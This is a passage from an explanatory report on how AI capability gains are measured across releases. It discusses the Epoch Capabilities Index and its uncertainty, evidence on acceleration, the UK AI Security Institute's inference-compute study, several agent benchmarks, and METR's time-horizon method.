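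Some gains appear in cheaper models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget model, scored 156.2, level with GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's main model four months earlier.

### What the intervals allow

Most neighbouring models in the table have overlapping intervals, but that is not enough reason to treat them as equal. The intervals for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, for example, overlap by almost a point. For the two models to be equal, the estimate for Opus 4.8 would have to be too low and the estimate for Opus 5 too high, both by a good margin, and two such errors together are less likely than either alone.

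The 90% margins are about 2.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.9 for Opus 5. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(2.1² + 2.9²), or about 3.6 points, rather than their sum, 5. This is the same calculation as for the unpaired comparison of test scores in the previous chapter. The measured gain of 3.9 points therefore has a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 7.4, which excludes zero.

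The errors are probably not independent either. Both models were tested on many of the same benchmarks, so if Epoch AI overestimated the difficulty of one, both scores are too high and the difference between them hardly changes. That would make the true margin of error on the difference narrower still. Epoch AI has since changed its method, partly for this reason. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainties and allows direct comparisons between two models.

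The same calculation for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 gives a gain between −1.5 and +3.4 points. This range includes both zero and the 2.7 points that the trend would predict, so the index cannot show whether the release brought no improvement or a typical one.

As long as releases come so close together, it will usually be uncertain whether one scores higher than the last. The difference between two neighbouring releases typically has a margin of error of 2.5 to 3.5 points, and the trend takes two to three months to rise that much. The gain across the whole table is clear, because the bottom of the interval for Opus 5 is 6 points above the top of the interval for Opus 4.5.

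### The releases of autumn 2026

After GPT-6 Astra launched, Jaeho Lee gave it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Sol's score is about a point higher than in the September data, so these scores are comparable with each other but not with those in the table.) A gain of 4 points in about two months is well above 2.3, but OpenAI now sells Astra as a more expensive tier than Sol, which may explain part of the gain. Anthropic's top tier gained less. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in September, so allowing for the revision, Fable 5.1 probably added not much more than a point.

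Lee also breaks the scores down by field. To score a field such as mathematics, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and refits each model's capability on that field's benchmarks alone, as its *Domain-specific ECI* describes. It then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record. In software engineering it scored 164, behind the 167 of Fable 5.1, which has a lower overall score. Astra's lead over GPT-5 is as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, but 70% as large in software engineering.

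The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the November releases on its own combined index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol 2 points above GPT-6.1 Sol, so two models that OpenAI released together improved on their predecessors by quite different amounts. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The index uses a different scale from the ECI, so these gains can't be compared with the yearly rate of 14 ECI points.

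Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 on the same index, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On the ECI, Opus 5 was about 3 or 4 points behind Astra. If the two indexes rank models similarly, the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was among the larger ones in that line.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the ECI too, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

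### Whether progress has sped up

The rise from 6 to 14 points a year is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it looks, because noise alone can make a trend appear to change. Ho and colleagues found the April 2024 break mentioned earlier by running a computer search for accelerations in the index. When they ran the same search on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag periods that deserve a closer look.

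Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve, fitted only to earlier models, predicted scores in the following months. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

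Frequent releases can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If each record is one data point, several small releases in quick succession count for more than one large release that reaches the same score. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with daily values, interpolated linearly between records, and reached the same conclusion.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not aimed much of their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study might have missed a real acceleration. Still, it is the only one of the four measures outside the companies' main focus. Epoch AI cautions that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The study is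 good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but it provides hardly any evidence about work such as drafting contracts or planning lessons.

Progress may have accelerated again in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their sources included the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

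With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help rival developers move faster. That hidden evidence is part of the basis for METR's overall conclusion, a doubling on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) highlights another METR finding, that it saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

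The public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best ECI score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 18 points a year to Opus 5, or 22 if the count stops in June with Fable 5, which scored slightly higher. The later rate is 1.4 to 1.7 times the earlier one, which is within METR's range. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 had the highest score of any company's model, so part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. That would explain why the top score across all companies rose at a steady rate over the same months.

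Anthropic's version of the index can also differ from the public one because it uses other benchmarks. Outside estimates placed Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April 2026, on the existing trend of the public index, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

### Do the points have equal size?

All of these comparisons depend on a point representing the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a release was a big or small step.

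He uses thermometers and exams as a comparison. A rise of ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, whereas test scores only put people in order. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better, or to say that the gap between 4 and 6 equals the gap between 6 and 8.

The ECI seems to measure the distance between releases, but Lewis traces those distances to the index's assumption that scores follow a sigmoid curve as capability rises. Suppose three successive releases take a score from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%. On the ECI's curve, those are three equal steps. If Epoch AI had assumed that scores rise with capability in a straight line, the same releases would have added 23, 15 and 7 units, a pattern of diminishing returns. Lewis points out that in the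 index's founding paper, a straight line with cut-off ends fits the data about as well as the sigmoid.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but not the broad picture. He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them test mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. He estimates that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. As an index adds more of these tests, it may come to favour the strengths of the newest models, which would make their scores seem to rise faster. This would explain why the index shows an acceleration in 2024 and WeirdML, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout, does not. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive,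 since benchmarks could have become steeper while the index still measured the models correctly.

The objection is right about the units. Agreement between indexes does not answer it, because two indexes built in similar ways from similar tests could share the same distortion. The choice of scale can also greatly change how large a gain appears. Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, which is ordinary progress for a few months. On METR's measure, the time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a larger gain than all earlier AI progress combined.

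Several of the findings above hold even if the scale's units are not equal. Stretching parts of the scale cannot change the order of the models, so Opus 5 stays above Opus 4.5. It also cannot make the total gain from November to July smaller than any of the four steps that make it up. A customer can therefore find each release unremarkable and still be using a clearly better model eight months later. Comparisons between steps of very different sizes probably hold too. Lewis accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without measuring, and only an odd scale would make Opus 4.7 a bigger advance than Opus 4.6.

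The ratio of 14 to 6 is less secure, and so is the statement that eight months of Opus releases covered half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both are true of scores on this kind of benchmark, but extending them to capability in general requires a further argument. The claim of diminishing returns has the same weakness, because showing that each model adds less than the last requires measuring the steps in equal units.

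Lewis advises asking narrower questions and answering them in units that are meaningful on their own, such as security incidents, jobs or money. He writes that the amount people will pay for an upgrade measures what it is worth to them, though it may not measure how much more capable the new model is.

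## What three generations gained when tested under the same conditions

One way to follow Lewis's advice is to count the tasks each model can do, because a solved task counts the same whichever model solves it. The most careful count comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compares six models on the same tasks, with the same harness and budgets: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The models came out over ten months, from May 2025 to March 2026. The comparison skips some releases in between, including Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1.

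### How the Institute ran the test

The five main benchmarks test software, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and health advice, but not security. The software tasks came from TerminalBench (86 tasks on a command line) and SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks), and the mathematics from 12 of FrontierMath's public problems. The researchers also used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many disciplines. They chose only questions that require an exact answer, because a model that can try repeatedly would eventually guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. The last benchmark was 100 hard conversations from HealthBench, in which a model answers a health question and is scored against criteria that physicians wrote. Programs checked the software and mathematics, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the exam and the health advice.

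Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of the attempts, the harness reported after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The model could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. Each attempt had a budget of between 5 million and 30 million tokens. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary.

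For the security tests, the researchers reused results from earlier, very similar runs at the Institute. Ten models, ranging from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), had tried 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden string of text by, for example, breaking into a website or cracking a cipher. Five models had also tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

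### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A model's score can rise because it solves tasks its predecessor couldn't, or because it fails less often on tasks both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues separated the two. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts, so a single lucky success didn't count. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve them. If a model solves a task in two attempts out of ten, the task is within its reach, but its reliability on that task is only 20%, too low for most practical uses.

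To estimate how reach changed over time, the researchers fitted this equation to each benchmark:

*u* = *α* + *β*<sub>gen</sub>*g* + *β*<sub>pass</sub>*π* + *β*<sub>int</sub>*gπ* + *ε*

*u* is 1 if the model can do the task and 0 if it can't. *g* is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. *π* is the task's easiness, measured by the typical success rate of the other models. The *β*<sub>int</sub> term lets the gain differ between easy and hard tasks, *α* is a constant, and *ε* is the variation the equation does not explain.

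The generation effect, *β*<sub>gen</sub>, is the change in reach from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty. A value of +0.25 means the newest model can solve about 25 more tasks in every hundred. For reliability, the researchers replaced *u* with the success rate. For efficiency, they used the logarithm of the number of tokens, which the last column here converts to a percentage.

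| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | +0.605 | no clear change |
| Security challenges | +0.488 | +0.218 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | +0.146 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.188 | +0.223 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.035 | +0.102 | −19% |

Reach also grew outside security. It grew most in mathematics, and by about 19 questions in a hundred on an exam that covers many academic subjects. The comparison even favours security slightly, because the security runs span twelve months instead of ten and include the restricted Mythos Preview.

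Ranking the models by score supports the same conclusion without an equation. The six models form 15 pairs of an older and a newer model. The study's rank correlations imply that, at the largest budget, the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 pairs on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and in 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, the newer model scored higher in only 8 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

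These gains came over ten months, and a customer who upgrades once gets only part of them. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after about two and a half months, a quarter of that period. If the gains came steadily, that upgrade would have added about six tasks in a hundred on TerminalBench, five on Humanity's Last Exam and one on SWE-Bench Pro, which few people would notice in a week of ordinary use. The gains on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the security challenges also came mostly on harder tasks, so someone with easy work would have noticed even less.

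### Where the sceptic has a point

The small gain in reach on SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. All six models, including Opus 4, could solve 71 of the 100 tasks, so reach had little room to grow. Some of the other 29 may be impossible, since OpenAI judged about 30% of the whole benchmark broken. The newer models could fix few problems that the older ones could not, but reliability on the tasks within reach still rose by about 10 points.

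HealthBench is better evidence of diminishing returns. Only 22 of its 100 tasks were within reach of all six models, which left plenty of room for improvement, but reach grew by only about 10 tasks and reliability did not measurably change. However, the newer models used about half as many tokens in their successful answers.

Some of this may be due to the grading. The researchers counted a health answer as solved if it earned more than 0.38 of the available points, the median across all attempts. When they had two stronger models regrade a sample, GPT-4o-mini's original scores typically differed from the new ones by about 0.24, enough to move many answers across that threshold. Such errors make a real difference in reach or reliability harder to detect. But they went about equally in both directions, so they should largely cancel out in the average scores, which also barely rose with release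 date.

HealthBench is also the only one of the six test sets in which the model writes advice for a person. The other five consist of verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and accurately by running a program or comparing an answer with a key. So the study refutes the claim that only security improved, but one medical benchmark with a noisy grader is not enough to settle the sceptic's broader argument that models have improved much more at verifiable tasks than at open-ended ones.

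### What a small budget hides

Most published evaluations stop a model much sooner than the Institute did. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the models gained beyond the usual limits. They converted those limits to tokens, since some are set in minutes or turns. Where the usual limits vary, the table gives the highest.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
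|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Newer models tended to make better use of extra tokens on three of the test sets. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. On TerminalBench and the security challenges, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models were still solving additional security challenges when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

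In an invented example, an older model solves 40% of a benchmark with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million, while a newer one solves 50% and 65% with the same budgets. An evaluator using the small budget would correctly report a gain of 10 points, and one using the large budget would correctly report a gain of 23.

Newer models didn't gain more from extra tokens on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens helped older models about as much as newer ones, and on HealthBench they helped hardly any of the models. The newer models also tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens, so part of their advantage is visible even under a low token limit.

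Few customers will spend 10 million tokens on one task. That many tokens would cost at least $80 on GPT-6.2 Astra at the November price, before discounts. A company might pay that for difficult engineering work, but nobody would pay it for a letter. Evaluations with small token budgets are therefore a reasonable guide to what a casual user gains.

Running a model several times and keeping the best result helps less with newer models. The researchers compared ten short attempts with one long attempt on the same total budget. The benefit of ten short attempts was smaller for newer models on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

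### How far the results carry over to ordinary use

Feedback on whether the model's answers were right made the test easier than most real work. A programmer can run tests to check the model's fix, but a person who asks an expert question usually can't tell whether the answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it.

The scoring was generous even without feedback, because an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even though a user would not know which one to trust. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

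Allowing models to resubmit answers raised all their scores, but it did not necessarily exaggerate the progress between generations. On TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting, apparently because they were right the first time more often. For a user who asks once and takes the answer, the improvement on those two benchmarks may therefore have been larger than the study's figures suggest.

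The mathematics result is the least secure. An effect of +0.631 on 12 problems means seven or eight more problems solved, so one or two unusual problems could change it considerably. The problems are public, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. The study's significance tests account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of models, and six models from two companies are a small sample for inferring a general trend.

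Both companies have since replaced all six models, and Opus 4.6 has had four successors in its own line. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by AI, lists 338 frontier and major open-weight releases between January 2025 and October 2026. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal numbers.)

### One release at a time

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also from June, allows comparisons between closely spaced releases. It sets 36 long tasks, such as making a program run faster or training a small model. The agent starts each task with a version that works but performs poorly, and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. The score runs from 0, for no improvement, to 1, and matching a human expert's solution earns 0.5 or 1 depending on the task. All models used the same harness and made three attempts at each task.

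| Older model | Newer model | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2 Pro | MiMo V2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.37 | 0.27 |

These are all Chinese models, and the MiMo, MiniMax and Qwen pairs came out only a month or two apart. Three of the four gained modestly and one got worse. If the older models varied from run to run about as much as the newer ones, that variation alone gives each difference a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. MiniMax's gain could then be chance, but Qwen's loss is too large for that. Qwen 3.6 Plus often used up its time limit without submitting anything, which may explain part of the drop.

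A model could also improve overall while getting worse at some kinds of work. Kimi's score for speeding up ordinary software rose from 0.37 to 0.52, while its score for developing models fell from 0.46 to 0.42. MiMo improved greatly on puzzles but got worse at programming graphics chips. A customer with only one of these kinds of work could have found the same release better or worse than the previous one, depending on the work.

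The harness affected scores more than any of these upgrades did. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another that included instructions to keep optimising. The difference is about seven times the gain from K2.5 to K2.6. For work of this kind, a user disappointed by a new model might do better to change the software around it than to wait for the next release.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on planning problems

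*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, revised 2026) covers a longer period under conditions closer to ordinary use, with one attempt per task, no tools and no feedback. It tests planning on 360 new problems in eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and running an elevator. The model receives a formal description of the starting position, the permitted actions and the goal, and must write out every action in order. A program then checks whether the plan works.

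GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Nearly all of the improvement came in the four months between the releases of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump to GPT-5's training in reasoning, which GPT-4.1 lacked.

Google's models gained less with each release. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The last gain, 3 percentage points, could be due to chance. But the researchers also tested the models with every meaningful name replaced by a random string, so that a truck or a city was no longer recognisable as one. On this harder version, the same three models solved 142, 203 and 231 problems, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain over Gemini 3 Pro was 28 problems instead of 12.

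A model that plans better is not always more useful. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program, solved 234 of the problems on a single processor core, some within seconds, using a tiny fraction of the energy the language models used. A firm that already describes its deliveries in this formal language gains little by switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models are more valuable to firms that have not put their problems into formal terms, but the study did not test that.

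### The models of autumn 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the Institute's full design on current models, but several recent benchmarks compare neighbouring releases on the same tasks. The most informative is *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), from the data-analysis company TextQL. *Argo-Bench* simulates a year of a New York food-delivery business, with 81 million orders in a database of 235 tables. In 210 tasks, an agent has to find fraudulent accounts, forecast costs, divide up budgets or build dashboards. The grader scores many of the agent's decisions by their effects in the simulation, such as the losses that banning the listed accounts would have prevented.

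GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.5 out of 100, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 36.8. The paired difference is 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from 6.8 to 19.1. OpenAI released both models in September 2026, and the newer one cost $0.49 per task, compared with $0.85 for the older one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 51.8, three times the 17.3 of Sonnet 5, which was about three months older. Its score improved in all five areas, including forecasting, where it rose from 2.5 to 34.6. Its cost per task also rose, from $2.08 to $3.74.

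Those are large gains for single releases, and apart from the fraud tasks, the work has little to do with computer security. The gains also depend on the effort setting. Sonnet 5.5 scored only about 25 at medium effort, 26 points below its score at the highest effort, so a customer who left it at medium would have seen a much smaller improvement over Sonnet 5's best score. TextQL ran each task only once per setting, and its simulated database is tidier than most companies' records, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how they would do in a real firm.

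An upgrade can also help mostly with one part of a job. On *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026), a test of computer-aided design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Opus 5 scored 51% in the same harness. Nearly all of the gain came from rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, where the score rose 22 points. The score rose only 1 point on creating designs from scratch and 3 points on tasks that combine creating and editing.

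Other recent steps are too small for these tests to detect. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, Opus 4.8 scored 22.8% and Opus 5 scored 25.2%, each with a margin of error of almost 2 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were similarly close, at 18.5% and 20.3%. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Opus 5 solved 28 of 30 solvable problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 alone solved six problems and Opus 4.8 alone solved two, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Opus 5 was nearly 4 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the ECI, one of the larger steps in that line, but a user could not have told which was better by trying both on these 30 problems.

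## Why a small gain in accuracy can mean much longer tasks

A long job has many steps, and one bad step may ruin it, so a difference between two models that is too small to show up on 30 short problems can decide whether the job succeeds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is.

### The arithmetic

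Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent of one another, and it never repairs one. It then completes *H* steps in a row with probability *p*<sup>*H*</sup>. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of job that the model completes with that probability:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 99% accuracy per step and a success rate of 50%, *H* is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it is about 138. When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is very nearly minus the error rate, so *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length, however low the error rate already is.

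| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | | 34 | 11 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 | 89 | 4 |

If each row were a new release, the second column would look like diminishing returns and the third like exponential growth.

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes its score on a short test. Out of 200 one-step questions, the less accurate model gets about 198 right and the more accurate one about 199. An evaluator testing the two separately would need to ask each about 2,300 questions for the half-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. On a 100-step job, however, the more accurate model succeeds 61% of the time and the other 37%.

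The effect is weak when accuracy is low. Raising accuracy per step from 60% to 70% lengthens the job only from 1.4 steps to 1.9. Sinha and colleagues place the sharp growth above about 80% accuracy.

### What happens when models do many steps

Neither assumption holds for real models. To see how, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models came from two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

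All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. It must have averaged about 95.5% or less per step, which means its accuracy fell during the runs.

Larger models completed longer tasks, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink within the range tested. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each model family.

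They then looked for the cause of the decline by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation will tend to follow a string of mistakes with another mistake. Large models showed the effect too. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but did worse when the record contained errors.

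Reasoning eliminated self-conditioning, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct result rather than the most likely text. The set-up also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in non-reasoning models too, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

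The last experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not get past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step was about 99.990% and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.948%. That gap of 0.04 percentage points is too small for any ordinary benchmark to detect, but it let GPT-5 add about five times as many numbers.

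A few lines of code could compute such a sum, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. On realistic software tasks, GPT-5's advantage at the time was much smaller. According to the older estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its time horizon was 138 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4's was 75, less than a twofold difference.

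A model can also complete longer tasks by correcting its own mistakes. A model that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes half of its errors lasts as long as one that errs on 0.5%. If it fixes nine in ten, it gets through about 690 steps, ten times as many as if it fixed none, even though its first attempts are no more accurate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But a model needs some sign that it has made a mistake, such as a failing test when it is programming. There is usually no such sign when it misreads a clause in a contract.

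### How METR measures the length of a task

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. The original set had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 took eight hours. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when testing the task.

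A model then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, they fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The probability of success is 50% at *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the probability is 80%.

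A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

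Under the simple formula, in which errors come at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. So success falls off more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, as one would expect if some tasks are much easier for a model than others that take people just as long.

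Part of this may come from errors in the human timings. METR (2026) estimated in a March note on its modelling assumptions that such errors make the best models' 50% horizons too long and their 80% horizons too short. Correcting them might cut the 50% horizons by about 30% and raise the 80% horizons by about 20%, which would shrink a fivefold gap to about threefold, close to what the formula gives. METR considers both corrections very uncertain, and could not rule out that the 50% horizons need no cut at all, or one as large as 60%.

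### From one hour to twelve in a year

The estimates in this table up to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
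| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 1.0–2.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

(METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026. The older figures predate that, and the later estimate for Opus 4.5 is 4.9 hours.)

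From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, each model's interval overlaps with the next model's, so the table is poor evidence about any single upgrade. The change over a year is clear, because the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is three times the top of the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

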